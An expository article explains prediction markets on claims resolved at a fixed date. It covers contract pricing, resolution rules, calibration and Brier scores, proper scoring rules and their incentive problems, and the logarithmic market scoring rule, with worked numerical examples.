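# Prediction markets for claims resolved at a fixed future time

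## What a contract on a dated claim is

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts on claims whose truth they do not yet know. A claim is any statement that is true or false, and a contract on it pays 1 dollar if the claim turns out true and nothing if it turns out false. Since the payment depends on nothing else, the contract's price carries information about how likely traders think the claim is. Economists, firms and newspapers use these prices as forecasts.

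Suppose a contract pays 1 dollar if the inflation figure published on a named day exceeds 3%, and it trades at 40 cents. A buyer pays 40 cents. If the figure is above 3%, the buyer collects 1 dollar, a profit of 60 cents. Otherwise, the buyer loses the 40 cents. The seller gains 40 cents if the figure is 3% or less and loses 60 cents if it is higher. Exchanges generally make the seller deposit those 60 cents at the start, so the two sides together have put in the full dollar that the winner collects. Either side can exit before the figure is published. For example, if the price rises to 55 cents, the buyer can sell the contract for a profit of 15 cents.

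Whether the bet is a good one depends on the trader's belief. Write p for the probability that a trader gives to the claim. Buying at 0.40 then has an expected profit of

p × 0.60 − (1 − p) × 0.40 = p − 0.40,

and selling at 0.40 has an expected profit of 0.40 − p. A trader who thinks the chance is 55% expects to make 15 cents on each contract bought. A trader who thinks it is 25% expects to make 15 cents on each contract sold. The same holds at any price: buying looks profitable below p, selling looks profitable above it, and at exactly p there is nothing to gain either way. For a risk-neutral trader, meaning one who cares only about expected money and not about how widely the results may spread, that is the whole decision. A single trade gives away rather little about such a person, only the side of 0.40 on which the belief lies. Getting the exact number out of one forecaster takes a different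 payment formula, a proper scoring rule.

### Reading the price as a probability

In theory, trading combines these individual decisions into a forecast. If many people trade, those with beliefs above the price push it up by buying, and those with beliefs below it push it down by selling, until the two balance. The economists Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, call the 1-dollar-or-nothing asset a "winner-take-all" contract and read its price as the market's expectation of the probability of the event. Their reading assumes risk neutrality, which they consider reasonable because the sums at stake are usually small. They add that the reading can fail when the event is correlated with how much traders value an extra dollar.

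Before the US consumer price index release due on December 10, 2026, the brokerage Robinhood's *CPI in November* page showed a price of 31 cents for a contract on the claim that consumer prices had changed by more than −0.1% over the month. This price is usually read as a 31% chance that the claim is true.

Prices also move, and they can closely follow the exact wording of a claim, as in an episode from 2003 that Wolfers and Zitzewitz recount. TradeSports, an offshore betting exchange, listed a contract that paid 100 dollars if Admiral John Poindexter, an official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, was out of his post by the end of August. Early trading put the chance at about 40%. On July 31 reporters cited Pentagon insiders who expected him to resign, and within minutes the price jumped to around 80. It went no higher because the reports didn't say when he would leave, and the contract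 would have paid nothing if he resigned in September. As August passed without a resignation, the price slid back toward 50. On August 12 Poindexter published a letter suggesting he would leave on August 29, and the contract closed that day at 96. For much of the month, the price depended in good part on the deadline, so traders who agreed that Poindexter would leave could still disagree about what the contract was worth.

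Resolution is the decision, under the contract's written rules, on whether the claim was true, and the resolution date is the day by which that decision is due. The American exchange Kalshi has published terms for an inflation contract of this kind. Kalshi's *YOYCPI* names the source (the Bureau of Labor Statistics), the exact figure (the twelve-month rise in the all-items index, before seasonal adjustment, to one decimal place), the last minute of trading (8:29 a.m. Eastern time on the day of the scheduled release) and the minute at which the figure counts (8:31). Later revisions do not affect the outcome. Since the bureau publishes only one decimal place, true inflation of 3.04% would appear as 3.0%, and a contract on "above 3%" would pay nothing.

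If no figure ever appears, the terms have Kalshi raise the index's growth factor over the last twelve months on record to the power 13/12. This gives thirteen months of price growth at the latest pace, so a last known inflation rate of 2.9% would become about 3.1%, and the contract would pay. A trader is therefore betting on the outcome under the rules, which nearly always matches the plain meaning of the claim but can differ from it.

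### Checking the prices afterwards

Once a batch of claims has resolved, anyone can compare the earlier prices with the outcomes in two standard ways. The first is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match frequencies. If prices are well calibrated, about 30% of the claims priced at 30% come true. The second is the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

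Calibration and the Brier score can rank forecasters differently. Suppose three claims fall due, and the first turns out true and the other two false. Ann gave each claim a probability of one third. Exactly one in three came true, so her calibration is perfect. The squared gaps between her probabilities and the outcomes are 4/9, 1/9 and 1/9, and her Brier score is their mean, about 0.22. Ben gave 80% to the first claim and 20% to each of the others. Each of his gaps is 0.2, so his Brier score is 0.04, which is better than Ann's because lower is better. His calibration is slightly worse than hers, because 100% of his 80% claims came true and 0% of his 20% claims did. But he distinguished the true claim from the false ones, which Ann did not try to do, and most people would prefer his forecasts.

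Three claims are far too few to establish anyone's calibration, which requires many claims at each level of probability. A market also has no single forecast to score, because its price keeps changing until trading stops. An essay in Asterisk (2026) dealt with this by using prices from 7, 30 and 90 days before each market settled. Its author also notes that the "probability" is usually the midpoint between what buyers are offering and what sellers are asking. A market full of near-certainties will have a very good Brier score, so comparing two markets means little unless they priced similar claims at a similar time before resolution.

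### A contract on a calculation

A second contract concerns twin primes, which are pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has a quick way to count them exactly up to a very large bound, but a formula gives a close estimate, which is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Suppose a research group has started a program that will finish the count for a bound nobody has yet reached, and will publish the result on June 30. The contract pays 1 dollar if the count exceeds the estimate.

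Traders in the inflation contract face statistical uncertainty, meaning they do not know a fact about the world that has yet to be observed. That fact may already be settled. By December 1, every November price has been charged, but inflation for the month has not been measured. Traders in the twin-prime contract face logical uncertainty. The answer follows from the definition of a prime number, which they all know, but nobody has worked it out. Surveys and experiments would not help, but a trader with a faster computer or a cleverer method could, in principle, find the answer within days.

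Textbook probability theory doesn't handle the second kind well. It assigns probability 1 to whatever follows logically from what one knows, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would value the twin-prime contract at exactly 1 dollar or nothing. Real people and computers run out of time long before they can work out everything that follows from what they know, so they can sensibly hold a belief of 0.6 about the count.

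The trading needs no adjustment. The buyer at 0.40 still stands to gain 60 cents or lose 40, and the expected profit is still p − 0.40, wherever p came from. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, accordingly put both kinds of claim in one class, claims whose truth will be known at some fixed time. In mathematics, they describe the class as questions about the values of primitive recursive functions. Roughly, these are functions a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before the loop begins, so the program is certain to stop.

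However, a program that is certain to stop may not stop by June 30. Some such programs would still be running after any exchange had closed, and a contract writer who names a date is also relying on an estimate of how fast the machine will run. The terms should state what happens if the program is still running on that date, much as Kalshi's terms provide for a missing inflation figure.

A fixed date makes it possible to pay traders by the outcome. The buyer and seller together put up a dollar, and one of them receives it on the resolution date. Without a date, that payment may never happen. Someone who sells a contract on "inflation will one day exceed 20%" loses on the day it happens, but if it never happens, there is no day on which the seller wins. The prospect of payment gives traders a reason to trade on their real beliefs, and the two accuracy measures also need resolved claims. Adding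 a deadline to an open-ended question makes payment and measurement possible, but it changes the question. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh observe that, in practice, markets on such questions often predict whether someone will prove a statement rather than whether it is true.

### Where people trade these contracts

The modern venues began with a university experiment. According to the trade publication InGame, three professors at the University of Iowa, Robert Forsythe, Forrest Nelson and George Neumann, set up the Iowa Electronic Markets in 1988 after the polls had missed Jesse Jackson's victory in the Michigan Democratic caucus. Its first contract paid 2½ cents for each percentage point of the popular vote that a presidential candidate won. Traders use real money, up to 500 dollars each, and trade through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell that the exchange matches.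 The Foresight Exchange, which dates from the mid-1990s, also let users post and accept offers, but in a virtual currency, on questions about science and technology as well as politics. Intrade brought real money and an order book to a much wider public. *Prediction Market Monday the History of Prediction Markets*, from the trade association The Digital Chamber, dates Intrade's launch to 2001 and calls it the most prominent market of its time, until the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued it for offering unregistered options to American customers. Intrade stopped trading in 2013.

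The three most important venues today are Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi. Manifold uses play money and lets its users write their own questions. Most trades there go through an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and trades with anyone at that price, though users can also leave standing offers. Polymarket, which opened in 2020, takes real money, using a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. It started with an automated market maker and later moved to an order book. Kalshi, which opened in July 2021, is federally regulated, takes ordinary dollars and runs mainly on an order book.

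Combined trading on the two real-money venues rose from 0.8 billion dollars in July 2024 to 53 billion in July 2026, according to the Pew Research Center's Radde (2026) in *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*. Very little of the money goes into contracts like the one on inflation. In the 30 days before November 20, 2026, sports contracts and combination bets made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume, and finance and economics together made up less than 1%, according to data that Chernikova (2026) reported for Fortune in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*. Those shares are based on each contract's face value, so a long shot bought for 5 cents counts as much as a near-certainty bought for 95.

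## Paying one forecaster for an honest probability

A sponsor, someone who will pay for a forecast, may need a forecaster's exact probability, which a single trade does not reveal. The sponsor can ask one forecaster for the probability of a claim, wait for the claim to resolve, and pay an amount that depends on the report and the outcome. A formula for that amount is called a scoring rule. As before, p is the forecaster's belief, and r is the reported probability. The forecaster can report any r, and the sponsor never sees p.

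Suppose a forecaster who reports probability r receives r dollars if the claim comes true and nothing if it is false. If the forecaster believes the probability is p, the expected payment is p × r, which grows with r whenever p is above zero. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 2% and another who thinks it is 98% both maximize their expected payment by reporting 100%.

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, considers a formula that also rewards low reports when the claim is false. It pays r if the claim is true and 1 − r if it is false, but forecasters still have a reason to misreport. A forecaster with a belief of 0.7 expects 58 cents from reporting 70% and 70 cents from reporting 100%. The expected payment is again a straight line in r, so it is highest at one end. The best report is 100% for any belief above one half and 0% for any belief below it.

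The sponsor needs a proper scoring rule, which is a formula whose expected payment is highest when r = p, whatever the value of p.

### Two rules that work

The quadratic rule pays 1 dollar minus the squared gap between the report and the outcome:

1 − (1 − r)² if the claim is true, and 1 − r² if it is false.

On a single claim, this is 1 minus the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. The expected payment is 1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r². Its derivative with respect to r is

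2p(1 − r) − 2(1 − p)r = 2(p − r),

which is positive while r is below p, zero at r = p and negative above it. The expected payment therefore climbs until the report reaches the belief, and falls after that.

The logarithmic rule, which goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, pays

ln r if the claim is true, and ln(1 − r) if it is false.

The expected payment is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), with derivative

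p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r) = (p − r) / (r(1 − r)).

The denominator is positive for any report strictly between 0 and 1, so the derivative again changes sign exactly at r = p. These are all negative amounts, but the sponsor can add a fixed fee or multiply the payments by a positive number without changing which report is best.

For a forecaster whose belief is 0.7, the two rules give:

| Rule | Report | Payment if true | Payment if false | Expected payment |
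|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Quadratic | 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Quadratic | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Logarithmic | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Logarithmic | 0.7 | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 |
| Logarithmic | 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 |

Under both the quadratic and logarithmic rules, forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they believe. For a forecaster who believes 0.7, reporting either 0.5 or 0.9 lowers the expected payment by 4 cents under the quadratic rule. Under the logarithmic rule, reporting 0.9 costs the forecaster almost twice as much, on average, as reporting 0.5.

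The difference is much larger near 0 and 1. A forecaster who believes 1% and reports 0.01% loses about a hundredth of a cent under the quadratic rule, or 1/400 of the loss from reporting 0.5 in the example above. Under the logarithmic rule, the same misreport loses nearly half as much as reporting 0.5 did. Neyman therefore recommends the logarithmic rule to sponsors who care about the difference between low and extremely low probabilities. However, the logarithmic rule puts no limit on the possible loss. A forecaster who reports 0% for a claim that comes true owes an infinite amount, which no fixed fee can cover.

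### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

Both rules are instances of a general construction. Under the quadratic rule, a report of 0.9 pays 99 cents if the claim is true and 19 cents if it is false. A forecaster with belief p therefore expects to receive 0.99p + 0.19(1 − p) dollars. Plotted against p, this expected payment is a straight line that rises from 0.19 at p = 0 to 0.99 at p = 1. Every possible report has a line of this kind.

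Let G(p) be the expected payment of an honest forecaster with belief p. Under a proper rule, no other report has a higher expected payment at that belief, so G(p) is the height of the highest line at p. The maximum of a set of straight lines is convex, which means that a chord between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The line for the report of 0.9 touches G at 0.9 and never rises above it, so it is a tangent.

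The argument also runs backwards. Draw any convex curve G over the beliefs from 0 to 1. When the forecaster reports r, draw the tangent at r, and pay its height at the right edge if the claim is true and its height at the left edge if it is false:

G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) if true, and G(r) − rG′(r) if false.

A forecaster who believes p and reports r then expects the height of that tangent at p. Since the tangent never rises above the curve, this is at most G(p), which is what honesty earns. The expected loss from misreporting is exactly the gap between curve and tangent:

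G(p) − [G(r) + (p − r)G′(r)].

For the quadratic rule, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p). At p = 0.9, the curve has height 0.91 and slope 0.8, so the tangent drawn at that point has height 0.91 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.75 at p = 0.7. The curve's height at p = 0.7 is 0.79, and the difference of 0.04 is the 4 cents in the table.

John McCarthy published a version of this result in 1956, and Leonard Savage published another in 1971. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gave a rigorous proof that also covers forecasts with many or infinitely many possible outcomes. The curve has to bend everywhere for the honest report to be the only best one. If the curve has a straight stretch, the rule is only weakly proper, because all reports along that stretch share one tangent and pay the same, so the forecaster has no reason to pick the true one.

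A theorem that Mark Schervish proved in 1989, and that Gneiting and Raftery restate, connects scoring rules to contracts. The quadratic rule is equivalent to offering the forecaster contracts on the claim at every price from 0 to 1, in equal tiny amounts. The forecaster's report is the price at which they stop buying. They want all the contracts cheaper than their probability p and none of the others, so the best report is p. The logarithmic rule corresponds to offering many more contracts at prices close to 0 and 1, which is why misreports there are so expensive.

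### Paying for work

So far we have taken the forecaster's belief as given. Forming a good belief usually takes work, such as reading, running a survey or, for the twin-prime count, using computer time. The forecaster will do this work only if it raises the expected payment by more than it costs.

Because G is convex, information never lowers the expected payment. Suppose the forecaster starts at 0.5, and a day's research will move the belief to 0.75 or 0.25 with equal chances. Without the research, an honest forecaster expects G(0.5). With it, the forecaster expects the average of G(0.75) and G(0.25), which is higher because G curves upward. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, therefore measure the reward for information by how much G curves around the starting belief. Under the quadratic rule, the research raises the expected payment by 81.25 − 75 =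 6.25 cents. If it costs 10 cents, the forecaster will skip it and honestly report 50%.

A sponsor with unlimited money could increase the gain from research by multiplying the payments. For a sponsor with a limited budget, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, looked for the rule that makes this gain largest among proper rules that always pay between 0 and 1 dollar. They proved that the expected payment under the best rule, plotted against the forecaster's belief, is a V with its point at the starting belief. For a starting belief of 0.5, one such rule pays 1 dollar if the forecaster's report was on the correct side of 50%, and nothing otherwise. An uninformed forecaster expects 50 cents and one who has done the research expects 75. The gain is therefore 25 cents, four times what the quadratic rule offers.

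If the starting belief is 10%, the point of the V moves to 0.1. A report above 10% pays 1 dollar if the claim is true and 44 cents if it is false. A report below 10% pays nothing if the claim is true and 56 cents if it is false. The sponsor must know the starting belief, but not what the research might find.

The V has straight sides, so a forecaster who believes 0.75 expects the same payment from reporting 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a little of a rule that curves everywhere fixes this with almost no loss. A mix of nine parts V to one part quadratic still rewards the research in the example with about 23 cents and makes 0.75 the only best report.

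The choice of rule can greatly affect the budget. Suppose a computer run costing 100 dollars would settle the twin-prime claim for certain, and the starting belief is 0.5. With the V, a maximum payment of 200 dollars is just enough to cover the run, because the forecaster expects 100 dollars without it and 200 with it. The quadratic rule needs a maximum of 400. According to *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022), any proper rule needs a budget of at least 2c/q if effort costs c and reveals the answer with probability q, which is 200 dollars here.

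When information is weak, the quadratic rule can do much worse than the best rule. Li and colleagues showed that it may offer a gain of only 1 cent per dollar of budget where the best rule offers 10 cents. But they also showed that no single rule chosen without knowing the starting belief can improve on the quadratic rule's worst case by more than a constant factor.

The V is best when research is a single step that the forecaster either takes or doesn't, and is less suited to research that comes in many small pieces. In a model that Neyman developed with Noarov and Weinberg, the forecaster has to state the chance that a coin of unknown bias will land heads tomorrow, and can buy practice flips today at a fixed price each. With a V at one half, the forecaster has no reason to buy more flips once it is clear which side the coin favors, even if the bias could still be 0.6 or 0.9. The three researchers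 worked out which rule leaves the smallest error as flips become cheap. The best rule depends on how much the sponsor minds large errors compared with small ones. Neither of the two standard rules is best for the average squared error. The logarithmic rule comes close to the best for sponsors who weight large errors more heavily than squared error does, and the quadratic rule comes close for those who weight them more heavily still.

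### Risk aversion and outside stakes

All of this assumes a risk-neutral forecaster. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes an analyst who gives a project a 75% chance of success and is paid under the quadratic rule, with a maximum payment of 100. An honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 50% instead, because that earns 75 whether the project succeeds or fails.

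If the sponsor knows how the forecaster values money, it can set the payments so that their value to the forecaster, rather than their dollar amount, follows a proper rule. Without that knowledge, few rules work. Liu and Saona studied which rules keep forecasters honest at every degree of risk aversion within a standard family of risk-averse preferences. Leaving aside reports of exactly 0% and 100%, they found that the only such rules either ignore the report or pay a fixed higher sum when the outcome falls on the reported side of 50% and a fixed lower sum when it doesn't. The second kind shows the sponsor only which side of 50% the forecaster's probability is on, which a single trade at 50 cents would also show.

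The sponsor can keep the forecaster's attitude to risk from distorting the report by paying in lottery tickets. Instead of 79 cents, the forecaster gets a 79% chance of winning 1 dollar. The report then affects only the chance of winning, and even a very cautious person prefers a larger chance of the same prize. The quadratic rule therefore works for any attitude to risk, as long as the forecaster correctly combines the probability of the event with the chance of winning the lottery.

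The tickets do not help when the forecaster stands to gain or lose money depending on whether the claim is true. Suppose an exporter will lose 1,000 dollars if inflation exceeds 3%. A risk-neutral exporter can report honestly, since the loss does not depend on the report. A risk-averse one will overstate the probability, because a higher report brings in more money if inflation exceeds 3% and so acts as insurance against the loss. Tickets do not remove this incentive, because a prize of 1 dollar is also worth more to the exporter when the loss occurs.

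Risk-neutral forecasters also misreport when they have a stake in being believed. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely enough to justify renting a banquet hall. The weather forecaster gets a kickback from the hall's owner if the mayor rents it. Suppose the mayor's threshold is 50%, the kickback is 20 dollars and the maximum payment under the quadratic rule is 100 dollars. A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 40% loses 1 dollar in expectation by reporting 50%, but gains the 20-dollar kickback. Any forecaster who thinks the chance is between about 5% and 50% does best to report 50%. To confine the lying to beliefs within five percentage points of the threshold, the mayor would have to raise the maximum payment to 8,000 dollars.

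If the mayor knows about the kickback, it is much cheaper to pay the forecaster 20 dollars less whenever the report leads to the hall. Boutilier proved that this kind of compensation works in general, as long as the payment and the outside benefit together form a proper scoring rule. When the sponsor knows the outside benefit only roughly, the forecaster may still lie somewhat, but Boutilier derived limits on how far the report can be from the forecaster's true belief and how much the sponsor can lose from the resulting decision. A sponsor can tighten those limits by choosing a curve that bends most sharply near the threshold, where a false report changes the decision.

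A forecast can change the chance of the event, as a published forecast of a bank run might. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) finds that when the probability moves toward the report, the report with the highest expected payment under the standard rules differs from the original probability. For example, if a chance of 70% moves halfway toward whatever the forecaster announces, the best report under the quadratic rule is 100%. Reporting 100% instead of 70% raises the chance to 85% and the expected payment from 79 cents to 85 cents.

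### Ten forecasters

A sponsor who wants more than one opinion could pay each of ten forecasters by a proper rule. This costs ten times as much, even if nine of them only repeat what the tenth knows. Under the quadratic rule, someone who knows nothing can collect 75 cents by reporting 50%. The sponsor also still needs a method for combining the ten numbers.

Forecasters who disagree also have a reason to collude. In Neyman's example, three forecasters put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%. Under the quadratic rule, their honest reports earn them a total of $2.38 if it rains and $1.78 if it stays dry. If all three report 60%, the average of their beliefs, they earn $2.52 or $1.92. They can split the extra 14 cents in either case, and the sponsor sees a consensus that doesn't exist. Chun and Shachter proved in 2011 that every proper scoring rule allows this whenever the forecasters disagree.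 Neyman and Roughgarden later found payment formulas that rule out such guaranteed gains by making each forecaster's payment also depend on the others' reports, but the members of a group of three or more can sometimes still all expect to gain by lying together.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed having the forecasters report in turn, each revising the previous number. Each forecaster receives the score of the new number minus the score of the old one, as Abernethy explains in *A Brief Introduction to Prediction Markets*. This gives the sponsor a single forecast and turns the scoring rule into a market.

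## The automated market maker

Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, calls this arrangement a market scoring rule. The sponsor picks a proper rule and posts the first forecast. Anyone who later changes the forecast from r to r′ receives

S(r′) − S(r),

where S is the score that the rule gives to a forecast for the outcome that occurred. The difference can be negative, so each trader first deposits the most that the change could cost.

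The trader can't affect S(r), the score of someone else's forecast, and so can only maximize S(r′). Under a proper rule, the expected value of S(r′) is highest when r′ is the trader's own belief. This argument covers a trader who moves once; someone who plans to return later may gain by misleading the others first. Traders who agree with the current forecast leave it alone and earn nothing, so the sponsor no longer pays several people for the same information.

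Suppose the rule is the logarithmic one multiplied by 100 dollars, and the sponsor starts the forecast at 50%. Three traders change it in turn:

| Trader | Change | Receives if true | Receives if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 50% to 80% | 47.0 | −91.6 |
| David | 80% to 60% | −28.8 | 69.3 |
| Erin | 60% to 70% | 15.4 | −28.8 |
| All three | 50% to 70% | 33.6 | −51.1 |

The totals depend only on the first and last forecasts. Written out, the payments are

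[S(80%) − S(50%)] + [S(60%) − S(80%)] + [S(70%) − S(60%)] = S(70%) − S(50%),

because every score in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If a thousand traders had pushed the forecast up and down before leaving it at 70%, the sponsor would still pay 33.6 dollars if the claim were true and collect 51.1 if it were false. The sponsor pays for the improvement from the first forecast to the last, and makes money if the last is worse.

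This also limits the sponsor's loss. Let b be the number that multiplies the logarithmic score, here 100. The sponsor loses the most when the final forecast gives 100% to the outcome that occurs. That forecast scores b ln 1 = 0 and the starting forecast of 50% scores b ln ½, so the sponsor loses the difference, b ln 2, or 69.3 dollars. With n possible outcomes and equal starting probabilities, the maximum loss is b ln n, or 230 dollars for ten outcomes and 691 for a thousand, although prices become hard to compute when there are very many outcomes.

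The logarithmic rule's unlimited penalty still applies to the traders. Someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 0.01% stands to lose 852 dollars.

Hanson designed market scoring rules for markets with few traders. If one person knows something about a claim and everyone else knows they know nothing, nobody will bet against that person, and the price in an ordinary market never reflects the information. Under a market scoring rule, the automated market maker takes the other side of the bet, using the sponsor's money.

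### From forecasts to contracts

Carla gains 47.0 dollars if the claim is true and loses 91.6 if it is false. She would be in the same position if she had paid 91.6 dollars for 138.6 contracts, each worth 1 dollar if the claim is true. The sponsor can therefore hide the scoring rule from traders and have a program sell them contracts, as long as the program charges amounts that produce the same gains and losses as the rule. When the rule is logarithmic, this program is called the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR.

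Chen and Pennock (2007), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, work out the right amount. Let qᵢ be the number of contracts on outcome i that traders hold, and let C(q) be the money they have paid in, up to a fixed constant. If outcome i occurs, traders as a group come out ahead by qᵢ − C(q), again up to a constant. For the two schemes to pay the same, this must equal the score of the current prices:

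b ln pᵢ = qᵢ − C(q), so pᵢ = e^((qᵢ − C(q))/b).

Exactly one outcome will occur, so the prices have to add up to 1. Adding them and solving for C gives the cost function

C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b)).

A trader whose purchase changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of a very small purchase is the derivative of C,

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b)).

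We can check the formulas with Carla's trade. There are two outcomes, true and false, and the program has sold no contracts before she trades, so C = 100 ln 2 = 69.3 and both prices are 0.5. If she buys q contracts on "true", its price becomes e^(q/100) / (e^(q/100) + 1), which reaches 0.8 when e^(q/100) = 4, or q = 100 ln 4 = 138.6 contracts. The cost function is then 100 ln(4 + 1) = 160.9, so she pays 160.9 − 69.3 = 91.6 dollars, an average of 66 cents per contract. If the claim is true, she collects 138.6 dollars, for a profit of 47.0 dollars.

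If Carla believes the chance is 80%, her expected profit is

0.8 × 47.0 − 0.2 × 91.6 = 19.3 dollars.

She would expect only 16.7 dollars if she stopped buying at a price of 0.7, and 14.8 if she went on to 0.9, since every contract beyond 0.8 costs more than the 80 cents she thinks it is worth. The 19.3 dollars can also be written as

100 × [0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5)].

The expression in brackets is the relative entropy between her belief and the old price, a standard measure of the information gained by moving from one forecast to another. Under the LMSR, a trader who moves the price to her belief expects to earn b times this quantity.

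The cost depends only on the holdings before and after a trade. Carla pays the same 91.6 dollars whether she buys all at once or in fifty pieces, and if she sells everything back before anyone else trades, she gets the full amount back. The buying and selling prices are the same for very small trades, but differ by a quarter of a cent for a single contract priced at 50 cents.

### Choosing b

The sponsor sets b before trading starts, and b determines both the sponsor's largest possible loss and how far a bet of a given size moves the price. The text after the table explains its last column.

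| b | Sponsor's worst loss | Price after a 10-dollar purchase at 0.50 | Final price with ten cautious traders who believe 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 0.816 | 0.793 |
| 100 | 69.3 | 0.548 | 0.739 |
| 1,000 | 693.1 | 0.505 | 0.579 |

When b = 10, a 10-dollar bet can move the forecast from 50% to 82%. Raising b to 1,000 reduces that move to about half a percentage point, but the sponsor could then lose almost 700 dollars.

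A large b has another drawback when traders dislike risk. Suppose ten traders all believe a claim has an 80% chance of being true, and each would just about accept an even chance of winning $30 or losing $15. They buy until the remaining expected profit no longer makes up for the added risk. Chen and Pennock proved that the LMSR behaves like an additional risk-averse trader who starts out believing that all outcomes are equally likely and whose risk tolerance is b. The final price is a compromise between this trader's initial belief and the beliefs of the other ten, and a larger b gives the initial belief more weight. With b = 1,000, the price in this example stops at 58%.

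Dudík, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, call this gap market-maker bias and separate it from two other errors. Sampling error arises because traders have only noisy information, and b does not affect it. Convergence error arises when someone reads the price before trading has settled. In their model of risk-averse traders who keep returning to the market, the bias grows in proportion to b as long as b is small. Each trade shrinks the convergence error by a roughly constant fraction, which is also proportional to b. A small b therefore gives a more accurate price eventually but takes longer to get there, because each trader can move the price most of the way to their own opinion with a small purchase, and the next trader moves it back. The best b depends on how many trades the sponsor expects, which is hard to know in advance, so designers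 usually choose b by simulating the market.

If traders care only about expected money, b is the price the sponsor pays per unit of information. A trader who can find something out expects to earn b times the average information it gives about the claim, so learning the answer to an even-odds question is worth b ln 2. A sponsor can therefore choose b by estimating what an answer is worth, or what it costs to find.

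The twin-prime count from the previous section took a computer run costing 100 dollars, and the starting belief was 50%. The run is worthwhile only if b ln 2 exceeds 100, so b must be above 144. With b = 150, a researcher who has run the program and knows the claim is true can buy 689 contracts for 587 dollars, which raises the price to 99 cents, and make a profit of 102 dollars when the claim resolves. The sponsor can lose at most 104 dollars, whereas the best scoring rule in that section required a budget of 200. The scoring rule needed more because a forecaster who skipped the work could still expect 100 dollars, while idle traders earn nothing in the market. However, the researcher must tie up 587 dollars until the resolution date to earn the 102.

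The capital needed grows without limit as the price approaches 0 or 1. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* lists this among the LMSR's practical weaknesses, along with the difficulty of choosing b for thousands of unrelated questions that users write.

According to the same 2025 paper, many casual users find it easier to follow a constant-product market maker, which holds a stock of contracts on each side and sets the price from the sizes of the two stocks.

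The value of information can also fall while the market is open. Everyone knows an inflation figure minutes after a statistics bureau publishes it, but the first trader to read it could still collect most of the sponsor's money if the program kept quoting the old price. Closing the market just before the release avoids this. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (2014) studies market makers for sponsors whose need for information declines over time. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026) proposes a program that mixes several cost functions, so that a trade's effect on the price can change with demand. The operator can also charge a fee on each trade to recover some or all of the subsidy.

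The sponsor's cost also depends on the starting price. Hanson (2007) showed in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that sponsors minimize their expected loss by starting the market at their own belief. With b = 100, a sponsor who believes the chance is 10% and starts there expects to lose 32.5 dollars if traders eventually find out the truth, compared with 69.3 dollars when starting at 50%. However, starting at 10% raises the maximum loss, because the sponsor can lose up to 230 dollars if the claim comes true.

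### Which cost functions work

The LMSR is one of many possible market makers. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2013), in *Efficient Market Making via Convex Optimization, and a Connection to Online Learning*, asked what form any reasonable market maker must take. They began with path independence, the requirement that splitting a purchase into pieces never changes its total cost. This alone implies that a cost function exists. If C(q) is the price of buying bundle q at the start, then anyone who already holds q must pay C(q + r) − C(q) to add r, because the two purchases together must cost C(q + r).

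They then added four conditions:

- Every contract has a definite price at every moment, which is the same for a tiny purchase as for a tiny sale.
- Buying a bundle of contracts never makes more of the same bundle cheaper.
- No bundle costs less than it will pay under every possible outcome.
- A trader with enough money can bring the prices as close as desired to any belief.

For contracts on n outcomes, exactly one of which will occur, a cost function C meets all four conditions if and only if it is smooth and convex and its prices can equal any probability distribution over the outcomes, except perhaps those that give some outcome a probability of 0. The condition on repeated purchases makes C convex, because the slope of C never falls if each unit costs at least as much as the one before.

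A sponsor who runs a separate LMSR for each candidate in a three-way election violates the condition that no trader can make a guaranteed profit. If the prices are 50, 40 and 30 cents, a trader who sells a small, equal number of contracts on each candidate receives almost 1.20 dollars per set and will owe exactly 1 dollar, whoever wins. A single LMSR for the whole election prevents this because its prices always add up to 1 dollar. The single market offers only a modest gain in speed, though. Dudík and colleagues calculated that, for the same market-maker bias, separate markets need between half and twice as many trades to settle equally well.

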